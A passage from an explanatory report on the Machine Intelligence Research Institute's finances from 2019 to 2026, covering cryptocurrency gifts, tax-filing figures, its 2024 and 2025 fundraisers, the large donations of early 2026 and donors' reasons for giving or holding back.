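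The day before MIRI announced this gift, Buterin unexpectedly gave the institute 1,050 ETH worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per token. The creators of several joke cryptocurrencies had sent Buterin huge quantities of their tokens as a publicity stunt, and that week he was selling many of them and giving to charity. He also gave 13,292 ETH to GiveWell.

The timing was lucky, because both tokens had fallen to less than a third of these prices by the end of 2022. If MIRI had kept the MKR until then, it would have received less than $5.2 million for it. Every $1,000 change in the price of MKR changed the value of MIRI's holding by about $3 million. The gifts lend some support to Ó Riain's first explanation for 2019, since two of MIRI's largest cryptocurrency donors gave again once prices were high.

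The gift was limited to $2.5 million a year, which could pay for 36 to 47 per cent of MIRI's annual spending of $5.3 million to $6.9 million from 2021 to 2024. It would have paid for about a third of the $7.7 million MIRI spent in 2020.

### MIRI's tax filings

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from the institute's annual tax filings. The filings closely match MIRI's own accounts, with contributions within $5 of MIRI's published total for 2015 and within about $3,000 for 2017. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. The campaign shares below are each year's campaign totals divided by that year's contributions.

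| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Campaigns' share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.66 million | $1.65 million | $2.26 million | 61% |
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million | 26% |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million | 43% |
| 2018 | $5.71 million | $3.66 million | $8.91 million | 17% |
| 2019 | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | 13% |
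| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | No campaign |
| 2021 | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | No campaign |

Campaigns mattered far less to MIRI by 2019 than they had in 2015, though they raised sums of the same order in both years. MIRI's budget had more than tripled, and grants and large private gifts had paid for the growth. MIRI aimed to raise enough each year to cover the next, and in 2019 it fell about $3 million short. Reaching the campaign's $1 million target would have closed only a small part of that gap. Open Philanthropy's grant closed most of it.

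The two gifts of May 2021 made up 77 per cent of that year's $25.8 million in contributions. To reach that total, MIRI must have recorded the whole MKR gift as income at once, although it could spend only $2.5 million of the gift that year. MIRI also reported a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, perhaps because some of the cryptocurrency lost value before MIRI could sell it.

If Open Philanthropy paid its 2020 grant in two equal parts, it gave MIRI about $3.85 million in 2021. Together with the first $2.5 million from the MKR gift, that would have covered 93 per cent of the year's spending without any of Buterin's ETH.

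At the end of 2021, MIRI's net assets equalled more than four years of spending at that year's rate. About $13.1 million of those assets was money from the MKR gift that MIRI could not yet use, assuming it had spent the first year's allowance. The remaining $16.5 million would have lasted about 2.4 years.

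## Why did MIRI stop running fundraisers after 2019, and what happened when it resumed?

MIRI (2025) wrote that it had not needed a fundraiser for six years because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021. Most of that support came from Open Philanthropy's two-year grant and the cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021.

MIRI's yearly spending also fell, by its own figures, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, as it came to think that such work, at MIRI and elsewhere, was going far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

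The pause probably would not have lasted so long without the spending cuts. MIRI finished 2024 with about $16 million. If it had kept spending $7.7 million a year, it would have spent $4 million to $7 million more from 2022 to 2024, leaving about $9 million to $12 million, enough for a year and a half at most.

MIRI was also less in touch with its supporters during these years. It sent no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024.

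### The fundraiser MIRI planned for 2024

MIRI planned a formal fundraiser for 2024 because it expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending. They stayed above that level because MIRI spent about $5.6 million, less than planned, and because most of the reserves were in US and foreign stocks and bonds, which did well that year. Late in 2024, MIRI projected that its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years, with spending of $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. About $5.6 million of that $16 million was probably the last part of the time-restricted MKR gift.

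MIRI therefore dropped the fundraiser and published a short update by Alex Vermeer, which invited donations but set no target or deadline. MIRI told readers it did not urgently need money. It wanted gifts, and even expressions of interest, as an early sign of whether donors would pay for its new strategy.

That strategy was the main source of doubt. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had told supporters that the institute's top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change", aimed at an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Many donors had paid for mathematical research and might not want to pay for advocacy. MIRI thought the change could also help, since the new case was simpler and the public had heard much more about the danger of AI since 2022. If money proved harder to find, MIRI would have to "drastically change" its plans.

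One reader complained that the update contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups working on AI risk. A member of the communications team agreed that it was light on details. Much of the year had gone into hiring, setting up new teams, moving to a larger office and long projects, including a book, that MIRI was not ready to announce. The staff member added that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made "a proper call for funds next year".

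This answer was frank, but it undercut the update, because if donors could reasonably wait, MIRI could learn little from a weak response about how they regarded the new strategy. The response does seem to have been weak. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million during 2025 while its reserves fell from about $16 million to $10 million, which implies that donations and investment returns together brought in only about $1.1 million before the next fundraiser. That estimate is rough because both reserve figures were rounded projections.

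### How MIRI arrived at a target of $6 million

MIRI launched a full fundraiser in December 2025, three months after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. The publicity raised MIRI's profile, but MIRI reported that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

MIRI based its fundraising target on a rule that it should hold at least two years of spending in reserve. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so it needed $16 million. It expected to have $10 million at the end of the year without further donations, which left a gap of $6 million. In its newsletter, MIRI (2025) gave the same calculation in months, saying it had enough for 15 months and wanted enough for 24.

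MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million. It thought its costs could exceed $10 million a year if it hired quickly and took on large projects. Reaching the stretch target would give it $20 million, enough for two years at $10 million a year.

The $6 million gap depended heavily on the two-year reserve target. Before 2020 MIRI had aimed for only 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves. Since $10 million was exactly 1.25 years of its median budget, MIRI already met the old minimum and needed only $2 million more to reach the old maximum. But it had reasons to be more careful in 2025. It was about to hire staff for a strategy that donors had not yet shown they would support, and it could no longer count on a large multi-year grant.

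The median budget was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly on AI governance) and $2.6 million for operations, which add up to slightly over $8 million because of rounding. Staff would cost $5.4 million of this, including $600,000 to $1 million for new people. MIRI wanted someone to follow AI news and help coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments persuaded the public, and someone to maintain relations with allies. It did not know whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more.

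### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's match

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme, offered to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI received by 31 December. Donors therefore had to give $4.4 million for MIRI to reach $6 million.

MIRI told donors that it would get the SFF money only if their gifts matched it. It had not said this about its 2013 and 2014 matches. SFF was already an established supporter. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits it with a total of $3,372,000 by April 2026, so more than half of SFF's support came from outside this match. But if SFF meant to keep to its terms, MIRI stood to lose money by falling short.

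The match may not have created new money for AI safety as a whole. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), by a blogger who advised SFF on its 2025 grants, says that the fund had even more high-quality applications than the year before and that many of the applicants were outgrowing its ability to support them. SFF could easily have found another use for the $1.6 million, so a donor who thought MIRI no better than the other applicants would have had little reason to care about the match.

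### What donors gave

Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the whole match but only 41 per cent of the $4.4 million MIRI had asked them for. With SFF's money, the fundraiser reached 57 per cent of its target.

Most of the money came late. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584, or 71 per cent, from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December alone. These figures put donations at about $1.22 million when 31 December began, $380,000 short of the full match. MIRI credits donors who rallied to secure it. The match probably helped, but 31 December is also the last day for Americans to make gifts that count towards that year's taxes, and MIRI's figures don't show how much each motive contributed.

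As of January 2026, MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in donations. It later added to this total money that arrived in the first months of 2026 but belonged to December under its accounting rules. This included pledges, cheques posted before the deadline, employers' matching gifts, and grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors pay into before choosing which charities will receive the money.

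MIRI's recap also contains two different totals, $3,402,437 in the progress bar and $3,409,437 in the text. Donations and matching add up to the first figure, so the second is almost certainly a typing error.

About 350 people gave, counting all anonymous donors as one. Of these, 155 had given before and provided 62 per cent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The other 195 were new and provided 38 per cent, about $3,500 each. Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall, who had helped fund MIRI's 2014 match, were among the roughly 50 people who gave about $5,000 or more.

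The new donors are encouraging for MIRI, since many presumably came because of the book or the new strategy. But the total number of donors was about the same as in the 2017 and 2018 fundraisers, before MIRI had a bestseller or interviews that reached millions. The newcomers roughly made up for earlier donors who did not return. MIRI has had 4,872 contributors in its history, and only about 3 per cent of those who had given before December 2025 gave again in that fundraiser.

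MIRI suggested that low cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced donations. Colm Ó Riain had suggested the same about the 2019 campaign.

### Was it MIRI's largest fundraiser?

MIRI called the 2025 fundraiser its largest ever. This is correct with matching money included, since the total was about $900,000 more than the $2.5 million MIRI raised in December 2017.

Excluding matching money, MIRI appears to have raised more in 2017 than in 2025. The poker players' match supplied $300,000 of the 2017 total, and everyone else gave about $2.2 million. In 2025, donors other than SFF gave $1.8 million, which is 18 per cent less, and the gap is larger after adjusting for inflation. The 2025 total was a record because of the size of the SFF grant.

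The 2017 figure was also unusual, because Vitalik Buterin and Christian Calderon gave about $1.13 million of it. All the other donors gave about $1.07 million. MIRI has not published its largest individual gifts from December 2025, but unless one or two people gave very large sums, its ordinary donors gave more in 2025 than in 2017.

### The gifts of early 2026

After missing its target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January, however, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. MIRI counted about $3.2 million at the time, including the match, so the gift slightly exceeded the remaining $2.8 million. The public target seems to have been useful even though MIRI missed it, because it gave a wealthy donor a specific amount to contribute.

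Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, almost three times what the fundraiser had raised. Moskovitz is a co-founder of Facebook and, with his wife Cari Tuna, the main funder of Open Philanthropy. His gift partly answers the question MIRI had been asking since 2024, whether people who had paid for its research would also pay for its advocacy. Open Philanthropy itself had given MIRI little since 2020. MIRI credits it with $15.9 million in total by April 2026, only about $1.3 million more than it had granted by spring 2020. That increase is too small to include Moskovitz's $10 million, so MIRI must have counted his gift separately.

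MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the two gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves, but its published figures support a smaller increase. It had expected to have $10 million. The fundraiser added $3.4 million and the two gifts added $12.9 million, for a total of $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much. By the end of April, when MIRI last updated the recap's figures, it would also have spent about $2.7 million of its 2026 budget. Investment gains or other donations could have made up some of the difference. Even so, $26.3 million would cover more than three years at $8 million a year, well above MIRI's own rule.

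### Donors' reasons for giving and for holding back

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning each year, named MIRI as one of his top five candidates in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he explained why he favours the kind of work MIRI does. He put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at around 50 per cent and thought that working towards a global ban on unsafe AI was "a bad plan", but less bad than any other he had heard. He admitted he had no strong argument for this and mostly thought the other plans were worse than people believed. Donors with more hope for technical research or for voluntary safety measures at AI companies would have less reason to follow him.

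The complaint about missing detail came up again in 2025, although that year's appeal described MIRI's work at much greater length. One critic wanted a list of MIRI's projects and their costs over several years, and asked why a donor who cared about results should prefer MIRI to charities that publish that information. An employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and that people who want to pay for a specific, known result should give MIRI less. The employee considered the book and MIRI's earlier research on the theory of rational agents clear successes, and thought the large research effort of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

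That reply is honest about how MIRI works, but donors still have to trust the institute's judgment, much as they did when it kept its research private. Advocacy at least happens in public, so outsiders can now judge it for themselves. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about the danger of superintelligence, with plans for cinema showings and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) was glad that MIRI was spending money on such work but doubted that this advertisement would persuade anyone new. rcc objected that it did not define superintelligence or explain why it might kill people, so viewers would learn only that extinction is bad. Another user thought this was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies.

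The gifts of 2026 also weakened the case for small donations. In 2025 a few thousand dollars helped MIRI claim matching money and affected whom it could hire. In late 2026 the same sum would go to an institute with more than two years of spending in reserve. One reason to give anyway is that MIRI now relies heavily on very few people. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that "Jaan and Dustin", presumably Tallinn and Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to the success of AI. A crash in AI shares might then leave them with less to give, and it would also reduce MIRI's reserves if most of them are still in stocks and bonds. Small donors are unlikely to replace gifts of $10 million, but they could offset part of such a loss.

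### Is MIRI running a fundraiser in December 2026?

As of 3 December 2026, MIRI does not appear to be running a fundraiser. The latest posts on its blog include policy memos and an offer of 1,000 free copies of the book, but no fundraiser. The previous year, it had announced its fundraiser by 2 December. It could still start one later in the month.

MIRI has little need to raise more money. If it spent $8 million in 2026 and received nothing after the two large gifts, it would finish the year with about $18 million, more than two years of spending at that rate. That reserve would cover less than two years only if its annual budget rose above about $9 million in 2027. This could happen, since MIRI told supporters in *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, that the new donations would help it make "bigger, bolder plans". The same newsletter introduced AI StopWatch, a service on which MIRI's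 writers publish AI news and commentary daily.
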